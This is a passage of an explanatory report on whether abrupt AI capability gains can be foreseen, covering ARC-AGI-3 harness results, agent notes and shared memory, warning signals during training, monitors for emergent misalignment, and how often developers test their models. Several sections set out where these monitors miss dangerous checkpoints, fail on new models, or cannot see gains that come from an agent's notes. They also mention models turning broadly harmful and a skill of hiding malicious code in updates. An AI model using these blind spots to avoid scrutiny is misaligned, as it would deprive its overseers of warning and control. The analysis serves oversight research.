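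Both studies may be right about the models they tested. Song and colleagues, who used GPT-4.1 in their main experiments, found that performance dropped when they removed the scores. Kwon and colleagues tested small and mid-range models and left those above 100 billion weights to other researchers. The effect of scores could plausibly depend on model size, since Pan and colleagues had earlier found that large models learn much more from arbitrary labels than small ones do. Running the reversed-score experiment on a leading model would help settle this. If imitation also dominates in that model, trial and error in context will mostly help with solutions the model was already fairly likely to try.

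### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether an agent can work out how an unfamiliar game operates by playing it. At each step the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, with no rules and no stated goal. People can complete all the games without instructions. The score for a level is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

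with a maximum of 1, and later levels carry more weight. An agent that takes 100 actions where a person needs 10 therefore gets 1 per cent. The square makes modest differences in efficiency look larger, but the score still reflects how much experience the agent needed.

No leading model reached 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark came out in March 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* listed a best score of 0.37 per cent, while *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, gives 0.51 per cent as the best verified score at launch. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.16 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra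 on ARC-AGI-3*.

All these scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, so the rise shows newer models doing better under similar conditions. Scores rose very steeply over calendar time, but each model has different weights, and none of them improved by this much through its context. Newer models probably scored higher because they were better at learning from context.

Part of the rise may reflect practice with similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public, and could have trained it on games of the same kind. There is no evidence that Anthropic trained it on the test games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It worked out the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first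 move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

The harness made as much difference as the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history. With the same weights, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

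ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways, using the standard harness and one called the Provider Adapter, which includes OpenAI's context management.

| What changed | Games | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | 7.8% | 30.2% |
| Model: Claude Opus 5 to GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 30.2% | 62.7% |
| Harness: GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and compaction | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
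| Harness: GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra's two figures are its best scores on each harness, at different levels of reasoning effort. When both runs use high effort, the gap is wider, with scores of 54.8 and 99.9 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which changes both the model and the harness.

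The harness results are also the best evidence here about learning within an episode, meaning a single run through a game. The weights and the games stay the same, and the main difference is how much of its earlier reasoning the model can use. Models that keep more of it do far better, so much of their success must depend on what they learn while playing. But OpenAI trains these models with retained reasoning and provides it in its own products, so the gap largely measures how much worse they do when a test removes their normal memory.

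With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize also noticed an almost binary pattern among leading models, which generally play about as efficiently as people do once they understand a game's mechanics. A model's performance can thus improve abruptly within a game, even though its weights haven't changed and the clues may have accumulated gradually.

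A harness can also shape how a model learns. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what had happened, and use it to plan. They report 95.35 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, about seven times its official score on that set. When the model scored below 80 on a game, they reran it with more reasoning effort and kept the better score, which favours their method. ARC Prize has not verified the result.

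Such a harness may contain a lot of human knowledge about the benchmark. At launch, The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game with a handwritten harness, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Retained reasoning and compaction are such settings, so the gain from them is better evidence about the models themselves.

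### Notes, skill libraries and shared memory

In the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, Astra chooses which notes to carry forward through a game. It recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand of its own. One entry, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", listed changes to two coloured mechanisms in the order Astra planned to make them.

These notes preserved a lot, but less than OpenAI's own memory did. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the adapter. Reasoning effort mattered greatly in the standard harness, where Astra scored 17.5 per cent at low effort and 54.8 per cent at high effort. With the adapter it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting, even with reasoning effort set to none. One explanation is that a model with only notes has to think a lot at each step to reconstruct its understanding of the game.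 Notes also make it easier to follow what the model has learned, since ARC Prize could read Astra's notes but could not see the reasoning that the adapter preserved.

A skill library stores methods as well as facts, often as programs. ARC Prize saw Astra build one in a separate harness that let it run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. It could build on earlier programs and check its model against the game, much as Byrnes's account of accumulation and selection requires. ARC Prize describes these tools but doesn't measure how much they added to the score.

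Accumulated text can also make a system worse. In Song and colleagues' creative-writing test, Self-Refine at first matched the method that used scores, then levelled off and declined as its context grew. They attribute such failures partly to mistaken feedback that the model writes and later treats as true. If each new note has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong and goes unchecked, a file of 50 notes has about a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one error. An error may do little harm if it concerns a minor detail, but a mistaken basic rule can spoil everything that builds on it.

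Raw records of failure have a similar problem. When Kwon and colleagues put past attempts in the context without scores, the share of outputs that copied the worst attempt rose from 0.7 to 3.1 per cent, while the share that copied the best rose only from 1.1 to 1.8 per cent. When a Reflexion-style written summary replaced the raw attempts, the model reproduced old programs less often than it did with no memory at all. A log of failures may therefore lead a small model to repeat its mistakes, and a summary may work better if it is accurate.

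Agents can also share notes, as OpenAI's agents did on a message board in July 2026. Sharing could make gains happen much faster. Suppose a useful method turns up once in every 1,000 attempts and each agent makes ten attempts a day. An agent working alone needs 100 days on average to find it. A thousand agents make 10,000 attempts a day, so one of them finds it after about two and a half hours on average. If they all read the same file, the other 999 can use the method straight away. To someone watching just one of these agents, the improvement would seem sudden and unexplained.

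The calculation assumes that the agents' attempts are independent and that every agent uses what it reads. Copies of the same model tend to make similar attempts, so a thousand of them may explore no more widely than a much smaller, more varied group. Kwon's results also suggest that models can fail to use a good entry, since even in the most favourable position, the best stored program accounted for only 13.2 per cent of the model's outputs. A stronger model would probably do better, but a shared file would spread convincing mistakes as quickly as good ideas.

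### Context compared with fine-tuning

The argument that learning outside training could outpace training depends on how the two compare on the same material. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts either in its context or through fine-tuning.

One dataset described fictional celebrities by name, stating for example that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. The test gave the description and asked for the name. With the whole dataset in its context, the model answered almost every question correctly. When it was fine-tuned on the dataset instead, it got almost none right, because it chose names that had appeared as answers during training. The model also did much better with context than with fine-tuning on syllogisms, which required it to combine two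 statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon".

The advantage was smaller for facts that formed a larger system. The researchers built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the real words with nonsense words. Context still helped with reversals and syllogisms, but hardly at all when the data gave only one fact about a category and the model had to infer the rest. Facts also interfered with one another as the context grew, so the researchers used only an eighth of the documents from their largest datasets.

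Fine-tuning worked much better when the researchers first had a model draw inferences from the data in context, then added those inferences to the training set. In many cases, the fine-tuned model then did better than one with the data in its context. Developers could use the same method to make an agent's temporary learning permanent, although this would change the system's weights.

The amount of data also affects which method works better. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, three examples in the context matched fine-tuning on 5,000, but with more data, fine-tuning kept improving while in-context learning got worse. In-context learning can therefore be faster than gradient descent when data is scarce, and more flexible with new facts. These results don't support the stronger claim that in-context learning keeps improving past the point where training would have levelled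 off.

### Large, rapid and general gains

None of these experiments shows a gain from context alone that is large, rapid and general. The ARC-AGI-3 harness results come closest. Better memory nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score across different games, and the benefit arose within each run. But the games share a format and have fixed rules and goals, and ARC Prize warns that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. The Game of 24 result is also large and rapid, but it covers only one type of puzzle, and the model learned about each puzzle separately.

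Most of these experiments could not have revealed a general gain, because the memory lasts only for one task or game. Kwon and colleagues did test whether attempts at one task help with another. On short Python problems, Qwen-3.5-9B earned an average reward of 0.250 when its context held its own attempts at the same problem, and 0.122 when it held attempts at a different one. The drop was less steep on ScienceWorld, where tasks share many objects and actions. Lampinen and colleagues cite work in which models given several similar tasks in one context learned the later ones faster than the earlier ones, which is some evidence of broader learning from related tasks.

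A stronger test would let an agent take notes on several hundred tasks in one field, then compare two fresh copies of the model in unrelated fields. One copy would receive those notes, and the other equally long notes with no useful lessons.

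## Warning signals during training

Developers can look for signs of a coming capability more easily during training than afterward, because they can save checkpoints, examine the model's internals and stop the run. Some signs appear in the loss curve, but researchers can find others only if they know which internal component to watch. A sign is a useful warning only if it comes early enough for someone to act and rarely appears when no capability is coming.

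### From the loss curve to individual components

The easiest signal to obtain is the total loss, which every developer already records. The formation of induction heads left a small bump in the loss curve, but most transitions are too small to leave a visible one, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. Even a clear bump appears while the capability is forming, so it gives little or no warning.

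Developers can see more by testing for one particular capability at every checkpoint, for example with Olsson's comparison of the loss at the 500th and 50th tokens or the log-likelihood trend that Perez and Nanda proposed. If nobody knows which capability to test for, software can follow the loss on individual examples and group those with similar histories. POLCA, a method described by Barez and colleagues, does this and has found concepts that models learned abruptly with no sign of it in the total loss.

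These tests mostly show when a change happened. A developer can get an earlier indication by briefly fine-tuning a weak model on the task of interest, which tends to make the capability appear sooner. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which the size of this effect in small models predicted whether the capability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

The best signals are precursors, internal changes that come before the capability itself. In one study that Barez and colleagues review, models trained to fill in missing words developed attention patterns that followed grammatical structure, and only later improved on a grammar test. Suppressing the patterns delayed the improvement. In another study, the components that recall facts formed before the model's factual accuracy began to improve. The circuit that Nanda found in a grokking network also grew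 for a long time while the network still relied on memorised answers.

Researchers call the study of how such components form developmental interpretability. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares it to embryology, and compares the more usual practice of taking apart a finished model to anatomy. One of its tools is the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how the volume V of nearby weight settings with almost the same loss shrinks as the tolerance ε gets tighter:

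V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

In a model with two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the weight settings with a loss below ε fill a circle of area πε, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight can take any value, so the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. A rise in λ therefore suggests that the model now depends on more of its weights having particular values. In transformers, changes in estimates of λ coincide with known stages of development, and overseers can estimate λ without specifying a capability in advance.

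But researchers matched those changes to known events after training had finished, and Barez and colleagues say that nobody has yet used λ to predict a transition. They make the same criticism of nearly all the evidence on early warning. Researchers typically work out a mechanism in the finished model and trace it back through saved checkpoints. Someone who knows which head became the induction head can easily plot its growth, but a developer during a run has to pick it out from all the other components that are changing.

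### Lead time and false alarms

Judging a warning requires at least two numbers, the lead time and the false-alarm rate. The lead time is the training step at which the capability appears minus the step at which the alarm occurs, so a late alarm has a negative lead time. The false-alarm rate is counted here over training runs, and measuring it requires some runs in which the capability never appears.

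An alarm can detect most failures and still give little or no advance warning. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested alarms meant to go off before a language model gets stuck repeating itself. On Mistral models, the alarms detected 99 per cent of failures but gave early warning in fewer than half of them, and the median first alarm came after the repetition had begun. These alarms monitored text generation, but alarms used during training can have the same problem.

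*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studied models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow material such as bad financial advice. Every ten training steps, the researchers gave the model 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activations had moved along seven directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. A predictor fitted to earlier runs estimated the rate of harmful answers from these movements. On new datasets, it missed 1.8 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0 per cent of safe ones. A predictor that used only the training loss missed 47 per cent of dangerous checkpoints.

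Yet the activation monitor rarely gave advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the first alarm came before the harmful behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four, so the median lead was zero. Nghiem and colleagues recommend the monitor mainly as a light screen for choosing which checkpoints to test more intensively. An alarm also doesn't necessarily indicate a capability gain, because the monitor detects changes in behaviour, and a model can start giving harmful advice without becoming more capable.

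The opposite problem is an alarm that comes very early and says little about when the event will happen. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured how much the order of two training steps matters. From the same starting weights, the software takes a step on a batch of data A and then one on a batch B, goes back, and takes the steps in the opposite order. The "commutator defect" is the distance between the two results, scaled by the sizes of the steps:

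D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η·g_A‖·‖η·g_B‖)

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the two sets of final weights, g_A and g_B are the gradients, and η is the learning rate. A large D means that the loss surface is strongly curved. On SCAN, a test in which networks turn commands such as "jump twice" into actions, D rose sharply before grokking in 11 of 12 runs, and in the twelfth no alarm was recorded. The longest lead was 112,000 steps in a run that grokked at step 115,000.

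Such a long lead is of limited use because the alarm does not reliably indicate when a network will grok. In two runs with the same learning rate, the alarm came at step 1,500, but one network grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Xu fits a power law in which the lead grows slightly faster than the time to grokking. An alarm that always went off at step 1,000 would produce much the same pattern, because the lead would be the grokking time minus 1,000. False alarms are also a concern. Xu's alarm requires D to reach both ten times its starting level and an absolute value of 20, but in earlier experiments on arithmetic, networks that never grokked still showed 30- to 50-fold growth in curvature.

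Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when a developer monitors many capabilities. If each of 200 capabilities had its own alarm, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per run, about ten alarms would go off in a run where none of the capabilities appeared. If each alarm meant pausing an expensive run, the developer would soon be tempted to ignore them.

### Critical slowing down

Physics offers a kind of warning that doesn't depend on knowing the precursor. Picture a ball in a valley, where the height of the ground F(x) stands for the quantity the system tends to minimise. In training, this would be roughly the loss, adjusted for how many nearby weight settings achieve it. Near the bottom, at x*, the ball rolls back after a small push δ(0) according to

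δ(t) = δ(0)·e^(−kt), with k = F″(x*)

where k is the curvature of the valley. The recovery time is 1/k. If random noise of strength D keeps jostling the ball, the variance of its position is D/k, and the correlation between its positions one unit of time apart is e^(−k).

In a continuous transition, the valley gradually flattens and k falls towards zero. If k drops from 1 to 0.1, recovery takes ten times as long, the variance rises tenfold, and the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Physicists call this critical slowing down. An observer who records the fluctuations can detect the slowing before the ball leaves the valley, even without knowing where the ball will go next.

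A discontinuous transition may give no such warning. A second valley becomes deeper than the first, but the first keeps its curvature, so the ball's small movements look the same until a large enough push carries it over the ridge. The copying transition that Lavie and colleagues found with softmax attention is discontinuous in this sense. But sometimes a system stays in the first valley until that valley disappears, and *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* (2021) argues that such instabilities do have precursors, because the valley has to flatten before it vanishes. An observer may also detect the first small region of a new phase before it spreads.

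Researchers in other sciences have tried these signals for longer, with mixed results. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) found that some abrupt shifts occur without critical slowing down, and that slowing can occur without a shift. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Watson, 2019) describes systems in which the valley gets steeper before the shift, so variance and correlation fall. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signals but never have a critical transition. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* reports that variability in financial markets rose before every known crash it examined, but also rose strongly on seven occasions when no crash followed.

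The amount of warning also depends on how fast conditions change. In laboratory experiments on a heated system that breaks into loud oscillations, *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) found that the warning time shrank as the experimenters changed the heating conditions faster. An observer also needs enough data to distinguish a rise from chance. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* calculates that when 50 years of data are just enough to reveal a rise in variance, about 75 years are needed to reveal a rise in correlation. If a transition takes only a few hundred training steps, the developer will get few measurements of it unless they measure very often.

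Variance is a less reliable warning signal in neural networks, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces the noise. If the curvature k and the noise D both halve, D/k stays the same and the variance gives no warning.

### Watching losses move together

In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2026), Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer proposed a way to apply these ideas to training. They start from the observation that a new capability affects many examples at once. Before the capability works, training must already have begun to move the weights in a direction that affects all of those examples. Their losses should then start to rise and fall together, possibly before the average loss improves.

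The method has four steps:

1. The developer chooses a probe set of n examples that should reveal the capability.
2. At regular intervals during training, software records the loss ℓᵢ(t) on each example i, and keeps the most recent W measurements.
3. From this window it computes the covariance matrix C, whose entries show how strongly each pair of losses varies together:

   Cᵢⱼ = (1/W) Σₜ (ℓᵢ(t) − ℓ̄ᵢ)(ℓⱼ(t) − ℓ̄ⱼ)

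4. It finds the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of C and tracks how spread out they are. (These are unrelated to the learning coefficient λ above.)

Each eigenvalue measures the strength of one pattern of joint movement. Hennick and Corlouer call their variance the spectral heat capacity, H. They also compute a participation ratio, PR, which estimates how many patterns are active:

H = (1/n) Σₖ (λₖ − λ̄)²

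PR = (Σₖ λₖ)² / Σₖ λₖ²

Suppose the probe set has three examples and the window contains four measurements. The three losses differ from their averages by (+1, +1, −1, −1), (+1, −1, +1, −1) and (+1, −1, −1, +1), so no two are correlated. If all three instead differ by (+1, −1, +1, −1), they are perfectly correlated. The average loss over the window and the variance of each example's loss are the same in both cases, but the eigenvalues are very different.

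| Correlation between examples | Eigenvalues | Spread (H) | Active patterns (PR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |

Computing the covariance matrix for 1,000 examples and a window of 50 measurements takes about 50 million multiplications, a tiny fraction of the compute in one training step of a large model. Hennick and Corlouer found that, without special tuning, H rose ahead of known transitions in simple linear networks, grokking, induction-head formation and emergent misalignment. They argue that it can even rise before one kind of discontinuous transition, in which training first finds a narrow downhill direction and then amplifies movement along it.

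H can also rise for reasons unrelated to an abrupt gain. For example, losses on related examples would fall together if the model learned a skill gradually. And if every fluctuation doubled after a change in the learning rate, the eigenvalues would grow fourfold and H sixteenfold. A developer therefore needs to know how H behaves in comparable runs with no transition.

Choosing the probe set is harder still. If none of the examples depends on the new capability, their losses may not change when it appears. A modest sample of ordinary text is enough to detect induction because repetition is common in such text. To detect a skill such as hiding malicious code in a software update, someone has to imagine the skill first and write examples whose losses would change in its early stages.

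### A scored forecast

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, points out that Hennick and Corlouer report neither lead times nor false-alarm rates, and sets out to measure both for a different signal: the previous-token head, a component that an induction head needs before it can work. The study is a single-author preprint on small models, but Howe tests more rigorously than most work on early warning does.

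The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers trained on the same artificial language. They differed only in their random seeds, which determine things such as the starting weights. Howe counted induction as having emerged when a model predicted repeated material better by at least 2 nats (giving the right token about seven times the probability) on two consecutive tests. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Aoyama and colleagues' equation predicts the timing from batch size and context length, so it would give the same step for all 30 models.

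The alarm went off when the strongest previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10. Howe found a rank correlation of 0.977 between the order of the alarms and the order in which induction emerged, where 1 means the two orders are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before induction emerged, about 15 per cent of the time to emergence.

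Howe also tested an alarm based on training loss, choosing its threshold with hindsight to give it the best chance. It ranked the models equally well, with a correlation of 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it was detecting the transition as it began. Correlations alone would not have shown this difference between the two alarms.

To give the forecast a margin of error, Howe used the first 15 models to measure how much the lead varied, and set an interval that should contain the true date 90 per cent of the time. The interval ran from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm and contained the date for all 15 remaining models. That is a good result, but 15 successes in a row are also consistent with a true success rate as low as about 82 per cent.

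Howe then froze the rule, published it and trained new models. In a blind test with wider models and less repetitive text, induction emerged within the interval in all ten runs. In a second blind test, with a newly generated language, it did so in nine of ten. The median leads were 1,012 and 987.5 steps, respectively.

To measure false alarms, Howe built runs in which induction could not form. Ten models trained on text without repetition, where induction would not have improved their predictions. Another five had only one layer, too few for an ordinary induction head. None of these 15 runs set off the alarm. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even in the models trained without repetition, but it did not. Each token in that text depended only on the one before it, and the models could learn this without attention.

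To make the simple rule fail, Howe next designed a language in which the previous token helped determine which tokens were likely to come next. A previous-token head was therefore useful even where induction was impossible, and the rule gave false alarms in all ten runs in which induction could not form. A second rule, which Howe had planned in advance, gave an alarm only when the head had formed and the model had also begun to improve slightly on repeated text. It gave no false alarms in those ten runs. In ten runs where induction did emerge, the order of its alarms across runs exactly matched the order in which induction emerged, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

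Howe describes the false-alarm rate as "certified" because, across the whole study, the correctly built rule gave no alarms in 33 runs without the capability. With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent. The measured rate also depends heavily on which comparison runs a researcher thinks to build. If Howe had tested only the first language and not the altered one, the simple rule would have looked safe.

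The fixed lead of about 975 steps did not survive a change in training settings. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and emergence 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size had a similar effect. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at about 84 per cent of the time to emergence, and proposed a proportional rule:

emergence ≈ 1.19 × alarm step, with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times

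Under this rule, an alarm at step 5,000 would predict emergence at about step 5,950, with an interval from step 5,550 to step 6,800. In a blind test at a new learning rate, emergence fell inside the predicted interval in all five runs. The rule transfers better to new training settings than the fixed lead does, but it is much less precise. Its interval in this example is 1,250 steps wide, compared with 300 for the fixed lead, and the emergence steps of the 30 original models spanned only 1,750 steps.

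Public checkpoints of larger models give some support to the order of events. Howe examined seven sets of checkpoints from three model families, the largest with about a billion weights, and the previous-token head came first in all of them. OLMo-2 had the head but no measurable copying ability at one billion tokens, and could copy by the next checkpoint Howe used, at 21 billion. Gaps this wide make it impossible to measure accurately how far ahead the head appears. In all five sets from the Pythia family, the jump came at about 2.1 billion tokens, and each set contains only one run, so they can't show whether the head predicts differences between runs.

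### What is missing at the frontier

Howe's alarm works because researchers already knew, from years of work on induction heads, that one component depends on another. For most capabilities that worry overseers, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, nobody has identified a comparable component. These skills probably rely on many mechanisms, most of which are also useful for harmless work. Howe created this situation with the altered language, where the precursor formed for another reason and the simple alarm failed every time.

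Frontier developers also lack comparison runs. Howe could train dozens of models on one consumer graphics card, while a frontier developer typically makes one full-scale run of each model. Without runs in which the capability can't form, the developer can't measure a false-alarm rate. Developers could afford smaller runs that block the capability, and Howe considers a library of them the most useful next step. Barez and colleagues describe models with 6.9 billion weights whose developers filtered text related to biological hazards out of the training data. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, so models like these could help test an alarm for biological skills. Blocking hacking would be much harder, because a model without the relevant programming knowledge would differ from the real one in many other ways.

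The third gap is that warning signals can fail when the training recipe changes. Howe's experiments on grokking covered 466 runs and included an alarm that combined several measurements. It gave a median lead of 10,400 steps with few false alarms. When Howe changed the training method in ways that shifted when grokking occurred, the alarm stopped giving useful notice, because the measurements that had suppressed false alarms no longer meant the same thing. A separate probe that needed no labels at first gave a lead of 34,200 steps, but a follow-up test showed that it was largely detecting the change in method.

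Nghiem and colleagues saw the same weakness in larger models. Their monitor missed about 22 per cent of dangerous checkpoints when they trained all the weights instead of a small added set. When they applied it without adjustment to a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, it missed all of them. Refitting it on data from that model reduced the miss rate to 16.4 per cent. Frontier developers change their data, model design and training methods between generations, so they would need to refit such a monitor just when they were least sure what the new model could do.

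If those gaps closed, the alarm might come early enough for overseers to act. In Howe's models, it came 84 per cent of the way to the capability's emergence. At that fraction, overseers would get about six days' notice of a capability that emerged on day 40 of a training run, enough to pause the run and test a checkpoint thoroughly. But Howe can't explain the fraction, and nobody knows whether it applies to any capability besides induction.

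### Why these signals miss gains with fixed weights

All these signals track changes in the weights. Once the weights are fixed, the loss on a given probe set is the same every time, apart from tiny numerical differences, so the entries and eigenvalues of Hennick and Corlouer's covariance matrix are all zero. The previous-token head keeps the same score on the same text, the learning coefficient does not change, and there are no gradient steps whose order could matter.

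Suppose an agent has built up notes that raise its completion rate on a 20-step task from 1 to 36 per cent. A developer who reruns all the training monitors on the model will get the same readings as on the day of release, because the improvement comes from the notes. Adding the notes to the probe examples would change the readings, but that would be a test of the agent in use, and the developer would first have to know that the notes mattered.

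Training signals can at most show that a model is about to acquire a way of learning from its context, as Howe's alarm does for induction. The formation of an induction head doesn't reveal which token pairs will later appear in the model's context. Similarly, a developer might learn during training that a model has become good at using notes without knowing what those notes will contain after a month of work.

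If a system keeps updating its weights after release, the developer could keep recording the same signals, as long as it can access each new set of weights. The readings would be hard to interpret because the training data would depend on the work users gave the system. Each copy that learned separately would also be its own training run, and the developer would have no comparison run in which the capability could not form.

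## Whether evaluations before release would show a gain

Evaluations before release can reveal gains from context or notes, which don't show up in training signals. To catch a jump, testers have to test soon after it happens, use tasks hard enough that the improved system still fails some of them, and give the system the kind of context and tools it will have in use. If they don't do all three, a large gain can look small or be missed.

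### How much can change between tests

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, are closer to four months. The table shows how much the horizon would grow between tests at each rate.

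| Time between tests | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 4.2 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 5.3 times |

Suppose a developer last measured a horizon of 12 hours and wants to take precautions before the horizon reaches 40 hours, a working week. After six months the horizon would be about 34 hours at the slower rate and about 50 hours at the faster one. To keep growth between tests below 50 per cent, the developer would have to test every 71 days at the slower rate and every 52 days at the faster one.

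Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* (2026) in February and expects to publish a new one every three to six months. It also publishes a system card, a report on a model's capabilities and safety, with each major release. If the model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last Risk Report, Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain how this affects its risk analysis. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, concludes that the model is no more capable than the most capable one the company already had.

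The second Risk Report followed on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It covers events only up to 15 July, according to thezvi's detailed review, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The last row of the table adds this delay of about a month to the six months between reports.

Developers' earlier rules scheduled tests by growth in effective compute as well as by elapsed time. Effective compute is training computation adjusted to count better algorithms as extra computation. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) required an evaluation after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) required one at every doubling, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed for one at every sixfold increase.

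*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) can be used to translate these triggers into time. It combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability, using the same method as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale. Among models trained with the same recipe, capability rose by about 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by 1. These figures imply that effective compute at the frontier grew about 26-fold a year, since e^(0.55/0.168) ≈ 26. The paper also found that the time horizon grows roughly in proportion to e^(3.69C), where C is capability.

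| Increase in effective compute | Time to reach it | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (OpenAI) | 2.5 months | 1.5 times |
| 4 times (Anthropic) | 5.1 months | 2.4 times |
| 6 times (Google DeepMind) | 6.6 months | 3.0 times |

These figures are rough because 0.168 is an average over three families of Llama models, whose values ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, so a fourfold increase could take from 3.6 to 6 months.

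At this pace, the old triggers would have led to tests about as often as a calendar rule does, but a compute trigger goes off more often when progress speeds up. In the scenario that Anthropic treats as most important in its August report, AI systems automate AI research and multiply effective compute by between 10³ and 10¹⁰ within a year. A fourfold trigger would go off every 73 days at the low end and every 22 days at the high end. Between six-monthly reports, effective compute would grow between 32-fold and 100,000-fold.

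A rule that requires evaluations when training compute increases doesn't apply when a model with fixed weights gets better notes or a better harness, because this involves no training. Anthropic's 2023 policy also required tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic's current rule on "significantly more capable" models applies when the company releases a model, so a new memory feature for an existing model could go unexamined until the next Risk Report.

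### From Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

In February 2026 Anthropic called Claude Opus 4.6 its most capable model. On 24 February it gave its staff an early version of a considerably stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. In the April system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a larger jump in capability than in most of its previous releases, with a particularly striking leap in hacking. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, so Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, for defensive work.

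Its tests of AI research skills give a more mixed picture.

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up language-model training | 16.5 times | 34.0 times | 51.9 times | 4 times |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | 5.3 |
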